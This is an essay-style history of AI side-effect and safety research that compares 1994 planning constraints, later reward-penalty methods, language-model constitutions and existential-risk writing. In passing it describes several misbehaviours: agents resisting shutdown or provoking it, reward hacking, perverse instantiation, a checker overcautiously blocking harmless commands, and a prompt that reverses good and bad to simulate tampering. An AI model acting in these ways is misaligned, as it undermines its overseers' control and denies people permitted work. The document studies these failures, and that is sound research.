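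The 1994 warning appears among the short-term priorities, beside self-driving cars and automated trading, while Good and Vinge appear in a long-term passage on verifying systems that repeatedly improve themselves. According to that passage, a sufficiently powerful formal system has no obvious way to establish that a similar system is reliable without becoming inconsistent. Gordon's rovers didn't raise this difficulty because they changed only their finite plans, and the program that checked the plans stayed the same.

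Russell and colleagues also cite a 2006 chapter by Gordon, published under her later name, Spears, as one of two references for programs that let a designer restrict what a learning agent may do. Weld and Etzioni had cited the paper by Hammond and colleagues on stabilising environments as a forerunner of `restore`. Russell and colleagues cite it as a warning, because an agent that changes its surroundings to suit itself may make them worse for everyone else.

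### Negative side effects

The following year, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed safety problems that people could study with existing machine-learning systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls one of them "avoiding negative side effects". In its example, a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because this is quicker than going around and doesn't affect its reward. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also damage a wall or short-circuit a socket. Amodei and colleagues ask how to prevent such harm without "manually specifying everything the robot should not disturb".

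This is essentially the problem of the softbot and the full disk, except that Weld and Etzioni relied on a person to specify what to protect. Reward hacking, another of the 2016 problems, occurs when an agent earns its reward in a way the designer never intended. An early example of the same kind of failure is that Rodney, when asked for a core dump, might have renamed `paper.tex`.

Amodei and colleagues write that these problems had received "so little study", perhaps because earlier agents and their environments were too simple for the problems to arise often. Their section on side effects mentions the frame problem, an old puzzle about how to state everything an action leaves unchanged, and a 2012 discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong. They mention the 1994 paper near the end of the article instead, in one sentence among other calls for work on safety, and describe it as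 a proposal, focused mainly on classical planning, to formalise Asimov's first law.

This sentence does not mention that the 1994 paper had defined a class of side effects and shown how a planner could avoid them. The remark that there had been little study is still fair, since one six-page proposal and a few replies are not much research. The explanation for the lack of study is less convincing, because Unix was already complex enough in 1994 for a softbot to cause serious damage.

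The article considers several remedies. The simplest is to penalise the difference between the present state of the world and the state at the start, but then the robot would also resist changes that people made. A better version compares the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Doing nothing can be hard to define, though, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The measurement also depends on how the designer describes the world, so a spinning fan could count as constant change or as no change.

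Another idea is to penalise the power to cause harm, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it was not planning to pour the water out. `dont-disturb` would allow this, because nothing has gone wrong yet. But the best-known measure of an agent's influence counts how many different outcomes it can bring about. By that measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes scores very low, because it has only two settings.

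### A penalty based on future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind developed one of these ideas. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else, and it can't put flowers in a vase it has broken. They therefore gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks.

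Each future task is to reach a particular state of the world. If the agent needs *N* steps to get there, the task is worth γᴺ, where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. Closer goals are therefore worth more, and unreachable ones are worth nothing. The extra reward is the average of these values over all future tasks, multiplied by a weight β (beta). The agent receives it in full when the current task ends, and a small fraction of it at each step before that. In the experiments, every possible state was equally likely to be the goal of the next task.

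This example applies this to the softbot, using invented numbers. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that after the softbot has made room on the disk, its next task is equally likely to be any of four. Three of them take one step whatever the softbot does now. The fourth is to bring back `paper.tex`, which takes two steps if the paper is on tape and is impossible otherwise.

| What the softbot does now | Values of the four future tasks | Average |
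|---|---|---|
| Archives the paper, then deletes it | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Deletes the paper | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.68 |

Archiving the paper preserves about 0.2 of future value. Suppose it also delays the current task, which loses 0.1. If β is 1, the softbot archives the paper. If β is 0.3, the benefit shrinks to 0.06, less than the loss, so the softbot deletes the file.

This reward can also make an agent meddle. If a person is about to eat some food, the agent gains by taking it away, because eating it would make future tasks that involve the food impossible. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive with a baseline, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The program compares the agent with a hypothetical second agent that has followed the baseline since the start. It calculates how many steps each agent would need for each future task, and values the task using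 the larger number. The real agent gets no credit for being better placed than the second agent, so it gains nothing by saving food that the person would have eaten anyway. The proof that this works covers only worlds in which actions have predictable effects, which was also an assumption in 1994.

They tested the method in simple grid worlds. In one, an agent could interfere with a dish of sushi on its way to a customer. In another, a vase stood on the shortest path. In the rest, the agent had to get past boxes and could leave them stuck in corners or against walls. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per attempt.

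| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle them but still caused about one side effect per attempt.

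The second row shows why rewarding reversibility isn't enough. When a task can't be done without some irreversible change, the agent loses the whole reward whatever it does, and has no reason to avoid further damage. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking an egg, a change as irreversible as setting the kitchen on fire. Weld and Etzioni had also used an omelette, to introduce `min-consume`. Another example in the 2020 paper is an agent that should remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. The paper does not cite the 1994 proposal.

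### The penalty compared with `dont-disturb`

Unlike `dont-disturb`, the future-tasks penalty doesn't require a person to name each condition to protect, such as the state of a vase or a file. The penalty would discourage the softbot from emptying `paper.tex`, provided the softbot's description of the world included the contents of files. Retyping a paper of 50,000 characters would take about 50,000 steps, and if γ is 0.99, as in the exact experiments, the discounted value of a goal that far away is almost zero. Correcting a spelling mistake would incur only a small penalty, because a keystroke or two would restore the old version. A `dont-disturb` constraint on the contents of files would treat both changes as violations.

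But the penalty does not depend on what people value. If every state is equally likely to be the next goal, keeping an old core dump counts as much as keeping the paper. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that a change can be harmless or even welcome, so someone still has to specify which changes are bad.

The two methods also use different baselines. `dont-disturb` compares each later state with the starting state and assumes that only the agent changes anything. The future-tasks method compares the agent's situation with what would have happened if the agent had been idle, which suits a shared computer much better. But doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash.

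Comparing the world with an idle agent's world can also make an agent undo its own work. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. It collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because this makes the world more like the one in which it did nothing. `restore` avoids this by exempting any change that the goal itself requires.

It is sometimes useful for an agent to undo the effects of its actions. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it on the way out, because otherwise the wind will knock over a vase inside. A baseline that restarts from the previous state at every step stops the agent from putting the first vase back on the belt. But it also removes the reason to close the door, since once the door is open, the vase inside would break by default. Krakovna and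 colleagues prefer to measure from the start. According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna's group would prevent the agent from undoing its task by rewarding it for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from switching it off, a problem Omohundro described in 2008.

The methods differ most when the goal conflicts with avoiding harm. Because `dont-disturb` ranks above the user's goal, the softbot refuses the request. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.3 to 1,000, and kept the highest that still let the agent complete its task. If the softbot could make room only by destroying `paper.tex`, a designer following this procedure would keep lowering β until the softbot destroyed it. The lower β would also weaken the protection of everything else. In this respect the penalty is more like `restore`,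 which also gives way to the user's goal.

Most research on side effects has used Markov decision processes, as *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* notes, and very little has used the symbolic planners of 1994. One exception is *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), in which Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues define a side effect by how a plan affects other agents' ability to act. By this definition, the loss of `paper.tex` would matter because its author could no longer print it. Their planner penalises side effects and looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty, which is the kind of optimisation that Weld and Etzioni had rejected.

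In a survey, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar trace side effects to the unavoidable gaps in an agent's model of the world. More than twenty years after the 1994 proposal, they describe preventing side effects as "an emerging research topic".

### Rules in plain English

By the 2020s, a designer could also write rules in ordinary language and give them to a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall that roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws in 2009 because nobody could program rules written in English. By 2025, Google DeepMind, where they worked, was using language models to control robots.

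Sermanet and colleagues built a set of test questions called ASIMOV. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and asks whether an instruction is undesirable. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and is about to leave it without putting up warning signs. They had a model write many of the questions from hospital reports of real injuries. They made others from photographs of homes and offices, to which models added a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table. Other questions are moral dilemmas, including one in which a superintelligent machine has to make as many paperclips as possible. The collection contains almost three million instructions, but only 1,140 have human judgements to compare with a model's answers.

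They also tested what they call constitutions, lists of rules that a designer places at the start of a model's instructions. People wrote some of these, including Asimov's laws, and models generated others from the hazardous pictures. A model could also amend a constitution by inventing a case in which a rule gave a bad result, adding an exception, and repeating the process.

When given a constitution, the model had to classify an instruction by whether it violated the rules. To imitate a model that someone had tampered with, a second version of the test added a prompt to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution. The table shows how often the judgments of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people's.

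| Rules | Normal | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| The three laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The last constitution had the highest average, but it is nearly 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. Most of its advantage comes from the reversed test, in which a model without rules has nothing to rely on. In the normal test it beat having no rules by only about four percentage points, and part of that may be because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. A two-line constitution based on the idea of a good person did slightly better in the normal test, at 88.8 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro was an old model by 2026, and newer ones may need the rules less.

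### A second model that checks commands

Sermanet and colleagues also tested a method closer to the 1994 check on each action. Other researchers had tricked a model that controlled a simulated self-driving car into issuing dangerous commands, such as driving into a pedestrian. Sermanet and colleagues gave a second model the camera images and the command, and asked whether the command violated its constitution. The second model caught all the dangerous commands with the best constitutions, and also without a constitution, as long as its prompt made it reason through the situation and warned it about tricks.

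The experiment had only seven situations, so each was worth about 14 percentage points. All seven commands were dangerous, so a checker that rejected everything would also have scored 100 per cent. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the checker would block a harmless command, which was the main weakness of Gordon's fast test. In a live demonstration, a similar checker rejected cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing.

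Blocking a command can also leave the agent with no workable plan, as Gordon had warned. Sermanet and colleagues partly address this by having the checker suggest a correction. When a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the checker cites the rule about fire and proposes turning off the stove first. The 1994 planner similarly archived `paper.tex` before deleting it, but it could also determine whether the new step would succeed.

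Researchers still used Asimov's laws as a template in 2026. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) prompts a language model to analyse whether an answer breaks any of four laws, the three familiar ones and a "zeroth" law that puts humanity as a whole above individuals. It also prompts for an answer that obeys all four without mentioning them. The laws here apply to what a model writes, which a person can still ignore, but the person can't tell from the answer which laws shaped it.

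### Harms that nobody listed

One of the generated constitutions for robots includes the rule "I should respect the privacy and property of others." If a softbot had a language-model checker that applied this rule, the checker could stop it from deleting or emptying the only copy of `paper.tex`. It could also protect other people's mail, and perhaps the researcher who doesn't want strangers to find an e-mail address. Weld and Etzioni would have had to think of each of these cases in advance and write a separate constraint for it.

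The drawback is that nobody can be sure how the checker will apply the rule. Under the 1994 definition, logic determines whether a plan violates a condition. On the ASIMOV injury questions, the best combination of model and constitution matched people's judgements 94.67 per cent of the time. If a checker were that accurate on every action and its mistakes were independent, it would have about a two-in-three chance of misjudging at least one action in a plan of twenty. Most actions in a real plan are easier to judge than these questions, so the risk may be far smaller, but nobody can prove that it is zero.

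A checker also has to know what an action will do. "Empty *scratch*" sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know the folder contains `paper.tex`. Sermanet and colleagues describe a robot told to deliver a cake when the package on its back is really a bomb. No constitution can help if the checker has no reliable information about the package. The 1994 planner likewise depended on complete descriptions of the world and of its commands.

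Rules in plain English can contradict one another, but `dont-disturb` constraints never do. The method that produced the best constitutions leaves out any new rule that creates an ethical conflict with existing ones, but Sermanet and colleagues still list conflicts between rules among its limitations.

Some generated rules also require the robot to report hazards, remind people about safety, and activate emergency systems when a situation becomes unsafe. Weld and Etzioni had expected users to find this kind of vigilance annoying. The ASIMOV scores measure only how well a model judges the instructions it is shown, so they don't show how often such a robot would interrupt people who were in no danger.

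## Why the two lines of work stayed separate

In their 2015 research priorities, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted Weld and Etzioni under short-term problems and cited Good and Vinge under long-term ones. Earlier citations between the two groups are hard to find, although both had been asking how to stop a machine from doing harm while it carries out an instruction. Several explanations are possible. Most are compatible with one another, but they cover different years, and some explain the behaviour of only one group.

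### Who cited whom

Nearly all of the 29 references in Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper concern planning or neighbouring parts of AI. The exceptions are an Asimov story and Leveson's survey of software safety. The paper doesn't cite Good's article, published almost thirty years earlier, or Vinge's, published about a year earlier. It does cite a 1991 book by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, as one of several attempts to make utility functions practical. Russell later helped write the 2015 priorities.

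Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about the dangers of superintelligent machines, belongs to the other line of work. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) lists a 2016 article by Etzioni as an example of scepticism about those dangers. He adds that "interestingly Etzioni was an early AI Safety leader", and cites the 1994 paper as evidence. In that remark, Yampolskiy comments on Etzioni's career without discussing his constraints.

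The table compares these works with the 2015 priorities and with Burden's history of thought about AI and human extinction.

| Work | Cites Weld and Etzioni, or Gordon? | Cites existential-risk writers? |
|---|---|---|
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Not applicable | Neither Good nor Vinge |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Both | Good and Vinge |
| Yampolskiy, 2021 | Weld and Etzioni | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro |
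| Burden, 2023 | Neither | Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro |

The table shows that the best-known agent-safety paper of the 1990s made no use of Good or Vinge, and that a detailed history still omitted that paper almost thirty years later. But the table covers only four works, which is a small sample. It leaves out the main texts by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro, so it can't establish that the existential-risk writers of 2001 to 2014 ignored the agent papers. It also leaves out Gordon's references and those of most other agent researchers of the 1990s.

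### Softbots and superintelligent machines

The two groups were studying very different machines. Weld and Etzioni say they used classical planning because the "positronic brain" of Asimov's robots was not yet within reach. Their method relies on the softbot being unable to alter the planner that checks its commands. A machine that could rewrite its own planner could remove the check, so anyone worried about such machines had good reason to look for another method.

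Yampolskiy (2020) states this choice openly in *On Controllability of AI*. He divides the control problem by type of machine, from narrow AI, which works only in particular domains, to superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He studies only the latter, because a solution to the hardest case would also handle the easier ones and because people may get only one chance at it. He considers deterministic systems, which behave entirely predictably, much easier to control, and gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program, which engineers can verify completely by examining its code. He would presumably place the 1994 softbot, whose actions all had predictable effects, towards the easy end.

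Yampolskiy's argument has a gap. He concludes that nobody can fully control the hardest kind of machine. If he is right, no general solution exists to apply to simpler machines, so researchers still have to study those directly. He accepts that work on simpler cases could serve as a proof of concept and add to the available safety mechanisms.

Existential-risk writers also used present-day systems as examples. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) survey proposals for keeping AGI from causing a catastrophe. To show that machines can act before a supervisor can react, they mention the automated trading that contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, and automatic defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people. They also admit that their sharp distinction between narrow AI and AGI is a simplification. A softbot that deletes somebody's thesis to free disk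 space would have served them at least as well as an example, because it does the damage by following an instruction.

Weld and Etzioni expected the question of harm to become "increasingly pressing" as people built more powerful and autonomous machines. So although the difference between the machines explains why someone worried about superintelligence would have little use for `dont-disturb` as a solution, it is a weaker reason for passing over a clear early statement of the problem.

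### Lists of harms and complex values

Another possibility is that the groups disagreed about what needed solving. Weld and Etzioni wanted an agent to respect conditions that a person had already written down, while existential-risk writers doubted that anyone could write down enough of them. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) draw on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. They suggest building on ideal preference theories, which base what is good for people on what they would want under ideal conditions, such as full information. A 1994 planner could not have used this approach, which has something in common with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

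In Sotala and Yampolskiy's example of a simple goal going wrong, a machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only things that were easy to provide. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that people are often unaware of their own values, which makes the difficulty worse than a long list would suggest. The owner of `paper.tex` can at least recognise the loss afterwards, whereas someone whose preferences the machine had altered might not object at all.

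The harm from an incomplete list also depends on how the agent chooses a plan. Suppose twenty plans would free enough disk space without violating the backup constraint, and one of them empties `paper.tex`. A softbot that accepts the first plan it finds, and is equally likely to find any of them first, destroys the paper's text one time in twenty. An agent that maximizes free space will empty the paper every time, along with every other file on the disk. Weld and Etzioni had chosen the first kind of agent to save computation, while Bostrom and Omohundro mostly wrote about the second.

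The two groups disagreed less than this contrast suggests. Weld and Etzioni knew that people disagree about harm, and they did not claim that their constraints were the right way to represent it. Both groups also thought plain obedience was dangerous. Weld and Etzioni begin by warning against an agent that "slavishly" obeys human commands. Yampolskiy's 2020 paper rejects a machine that simply follows orders, because orders conflict, language is ambiguous, and a machine may satisfy the words of an order in a way nobody wanted.

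Existential-risk writers call the last of these problems perverse instantiation. Burden illustrates it with a machine that solves world hunger by killing people when they become hungry, and another that seeks a cancer cure through forced experiments. Rodney's designers had already dealt with a small version, the core-dump problem, by adding a new kind of goal. Bostrom would probably have replied that a superintelligent machine would find the next loophole before its designers did, but the two groups were describing the same kind of failure.

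### Conferences, institutes and funders

The groups also worked in different places and had to satisfy different readers. Weld and Etzioni's acknowledgements list grants from the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and a University of Washington fund, and Gordon worked for the Navy. Their reviewers expected definitions, proofs and estimates of running time, and Gordon could also report measurements. Nobody could measure a superintelligent machine. Yampolskiy accepts that the evidence for this kind of risk is weaker than the evidence about existing systems, since no such machine exists to test.

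Much of the existential-risk discussion took place outside academic publishing. According to Burden, it developed during the 2000s in online communities and new research centres, including Yudkowsky's institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Even conventional scholarship could be awkward to publish. Muehlhauser announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would publish Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey itself because, at 60 pages, it was too long for a journal. A 33-page version appeared at the end of 2014 in *Physica Scripta*, a journal mainly for physicists. Researchers who followed planning conferences would have been unlikely to come across either version.

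These barriers were incomplete from the start. NASA sponsored the symposium at which Vinge gave his paper, and a few years later its engineers were using model checking on Remote Agent. By the 2010s AAAI, whose conference had accepted the 1994 proposal, was publishing work from the other tradition. A paper at its 2014 spring symposium disputed common theories of how an advanced machine's motives would work. *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares and colleagues, was published at one of its 2015 workshops and examined whether people could correct or switch off an advanced machine.

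Burden's summary of *Corrigibility* shows how close the two lines of work had become in their style of argument. The machine has a shutdown button, and the designer must decide how much the machine values having it pressed. If the value is too low, the machine will resist. If it is too high, the machine will try to provoke people into pressing the button. If the designer makes the machine exactly indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things turn out extremely well. This is a precise result about an idealised agent, the kind that planning researchers had been publishing for years, and like many of their papers, it leaves a hard question open.

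Separate institutions therefore explain a good deal of the divide between the two lines of work in the 1990s and 2000s, when a reader on one side would rarely have come across work from the other, but much less of it after about 2014. The effect of funding has to be inferred to a greater extent, because the acknowledgements show who paid for the agent research but not whether the funders would have objected to a paragraph about Vinge.

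### Doubts about superintelligence

Judging by the report of the 2009 AAAI panel, many prominent AI researchers considered an intelligence explosion unlikely. Etzioni's own doubts are clearer from the titles of his later work. His 2016 article in MIT Technology Review, which Yampolskiy cites, was titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". That November, he gave a TEDx talk called "Artificial Intelligence will empower us, not exterminate us".

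Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine six weeks after the article appeared, with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". By then Etzioni had cited Russell's work on utility functions, and Russell had quoted the warning from Etzioni's 1994 paper, so unfamiliarity with each other's work does not explain their disagreement in 2016.

Etzioni continued to think about how AI systems might harm people. Robohub's *Isaac Asimov’s 3 laws of AI* (2017) reports three rules that he proposed in the New York Times as an update of Asimov's:

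1. An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator.
2. It must make clear that it is not human.
3. It may not keep or disclose confidential information without explicit approval from the source.

According to Robohub, Etzioni wanted to start a discussion leading to a real United Nations handbook of robotics that would regulate the AI business without thwarting it.

These rules address different harms than the 1994 constraints did. A person who deletes her own paper breaks no law, so the first rule would not stop her softbot from deleting it, though it might protect a colleague's file. The third rule would apply to the confidential budget memos in Etzioni and Weld's Mitchell example, which the backup constraint does not protect. None of the rules specifies how a planner should check an action. Etzioni had moved from conditions that a program could test to obligations that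 a court or regulator would have to interpret.

Etzioni's scepticism about extinction was compatible with an interest in safer agents. It could also explain why an agent researcher would leave Vinge out of a paper, since few people cite a prediction they consider irrelevant. But it doesn't explain why existential-risk writers left out the agent papers. His statements also date from 2016 and 2017, so they don't establish what he thought in 1994, whether he later changed his mind, or whether Weld agreed with him.

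Yampolskiy argues that some AI researchers are sceptical because they lack expertise in safety, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. Others, he says, don't know the literature or have careers that depend on the unrestricted development of AI. The point about expertise doesn't fit Etzioni well, since Yampolskiy himself calls him an early leader in AI safety. A conflict of interest is more plausible, since Etzioni ran an AI institute in 2017. But people at institutes that study the danger also have something at stake, and neither group's interests show who is right.

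Yampolskiy also treats the 2009 panel unfairly. He describes an extreme group of "AI Risk Deniers" who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use, and immediately gives the panel as an example. Yet the panel called for more research on verification, and some of its members had done such research. Anyone who confuses doubting an intelligence explosion with thinking that machines need no safeguards will have trouble seeing why a sceptic might have written a useful paper on safety.

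### Researchers who moved on

The agent-safety work may also have slowed because the people who began it moved on to other work. By 2017 Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, and Gordon had come to doubt that formal methods could handle complex real-world problems. If nobody was extending the early papers, newcomers would have been less likely to find them.

However, a change of job is poor evidence that a line of research has ended. Weld and Etzioni still planned further work on thrifty agents in 1994, and other researchers held meetings on agent safety from 2001 to 2006, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom were developing their ideas. Existential-risk writers who looked for research on safe agents would have found a small but active field.

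A change in technology better explains the later neglect. Burden dates the rapid growth of neural networks from 2012, when faster hardware allowed researchers to train much larger ones. A neural network learns from examples, gives no reasons for its answers, and has no formal guarantee about its behaviour. The 1994 check requires a list of actions with every effect written out. An engineer who has trained a network to control a robot may have no such list, and would have to write one before `dont-disturb` could be useful.

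This probably helps explain why Krakovna and colleagues developed a penalty for side effects in 2020 without citing the 1994 proposal. Their agents learned from rewards, so they could have borrowed little directly from a planning algorithm. But it can't explain why the two lines of work stayed separate before 2012, when symbolic planning was still a familiar part of AI research.

### Histories that begin elsewhere

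Later accounts can also make two groups look further apart than they were. Burden's 2023 chapter begins with *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler and Asimov's laws, as expressions of an old fear that people's creations will turn against them. It then discusses Turing, Good and Vinge, and describes most twentieth-century thought about human-level AI and its values as extremely speculative. It dates more rigorous work to the 2000s, with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and a third period, with more experiments and more money, to shortly after the publication of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

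The chapter does not mention Weld, Etzioni, Gordon or the 2009 panel. Its stated subject is the prevention of risks at least as serious as human extinction, which is an obvious reason to leave out a program that deletes files. Its description of early thought is also about human-level AI, which Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have.

But the chapter goes beyond that subject when it covers recent years. Burden describes several tests for unsafe behaviour in simple simulated worlds, including SafeLife, which measures an agent's side effects in a constantly changing grid. He also covers penalties for side effects, and says this research is useful for self-driving cars and other robots expected in the near future. It is hard to see why a history that includes side effects in a grid world should exclude those on a Unix disk.

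The chapter's references also omit the 2015 research priorities and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, both of which cite the 1994 paper and could have led a reader to it. Someone who starts with Burden will reasonably conclude that researchers first tried to formalise the avoidance of harm after 2000, although Weld and Etzioni had published exact definitions and an algorithm in 1994.

Changes in vocabulary may have made it easier for the two lines of work to stay separate. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, says that people concerned about existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" in about 2015. In the author's view, they hoped to make their concern more respectable by including ordinary problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The broader meaning then caused confusion, and some of them began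 to write about "existential safety" to distinguish their subject. "Alignment" came into use around the same time for the problem of keeping a superintelligent machine from pursuing the wrong goals.

This is one participant's recollection, and others may remember the change differently. If it is right, people applied the name "AI safety" to the 1994 paper only in retrospect, as when Yampolskiy called Etzioni one of the early leaders of AI safety. By then, people writing histories of only the existential kind of AI safety already had a newer phrase they could use.

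The separation was already visible in the references of 1994, so selective histories can't have caused it. They can make it look greater than it was by omitting contacts such as the 2009 panel and Muehlhauser's interview with Gordon.

### How researchers have measured the field's divisions

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured a different division, between AI safety and AI ethics, by comparing 1,780 papers on safety with 1,770 on ethics. All the ethics papers came from two conferences that began in 2018. Safety had no comparable conference, so they started with 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from their own 2025 study and added 1,397 from 35 laboratories and organisations and from individual researchers.

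The researchers worked from titles and abstracts. One program used word counts to find the words typical of each group, and another estimated how similar the abstracts were in meaning. One researcher then assigned each paper up to three categories of risk, from a list of 60 for ethics and 56 for safety, and up to three kinds of remedy. This researcher saw the papers in random order, but nobody else categorized them, so it is unknown how often another person would have chosen differently.

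The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination and related harms, and the safety papers with unsuitable design choices and poor testing. Unlike many ethics researchers, safety researchers almost never involved the people affected by a system in its design. But both groups worked on explaining how AI systems reach decisions, on unreliable tests and on weak governance. Both also tried to find out what people value and build it into machines, a problem that Muehlhauser and Helm had considered very difficult.

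The abstracts grew more alike over the years, mainly because the safety papers moved closer to the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have caused part of this by making everyone's prose more similar.

They also describe four ways divided groups can deal with each other: attacking one another, refusing to engage, working side by side without much contact, and looking for shared problems while being honest about disagreements. They warn that working side by side can lead one group to "rediscover" the other's ideas without citing them. This fairly describes how *Concrete Problems* and later research on side effects returned to questions from 1994, although *Concrete Problems* cited the earlier paper. But applying their warning here is an inference from a different case. The study compares what papers are about and does not count citations, and its ethics papers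 start more than twenty years after the 1994 proposal.

The 2015 priorities and the 2009 panel also fit the third pattern, because both separated short-term problems from long-term ones. Refusal to engage, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use to mean a deliberate choice, is harder to find in the 1990s. Weld and Etzioni don't mention Vinge, but they may just not have read him.

The categories in the 2026 study don't match the older division. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the side effects of "greedy agent behavior" as an example of a risk that ethics researchers study, and formal verification as an example of a method from safety research. Taken literally, this assigns Weld and Etzioni's problem to ethics and Gordon's method to safety, even though she developed her method partly in answer to their paper.
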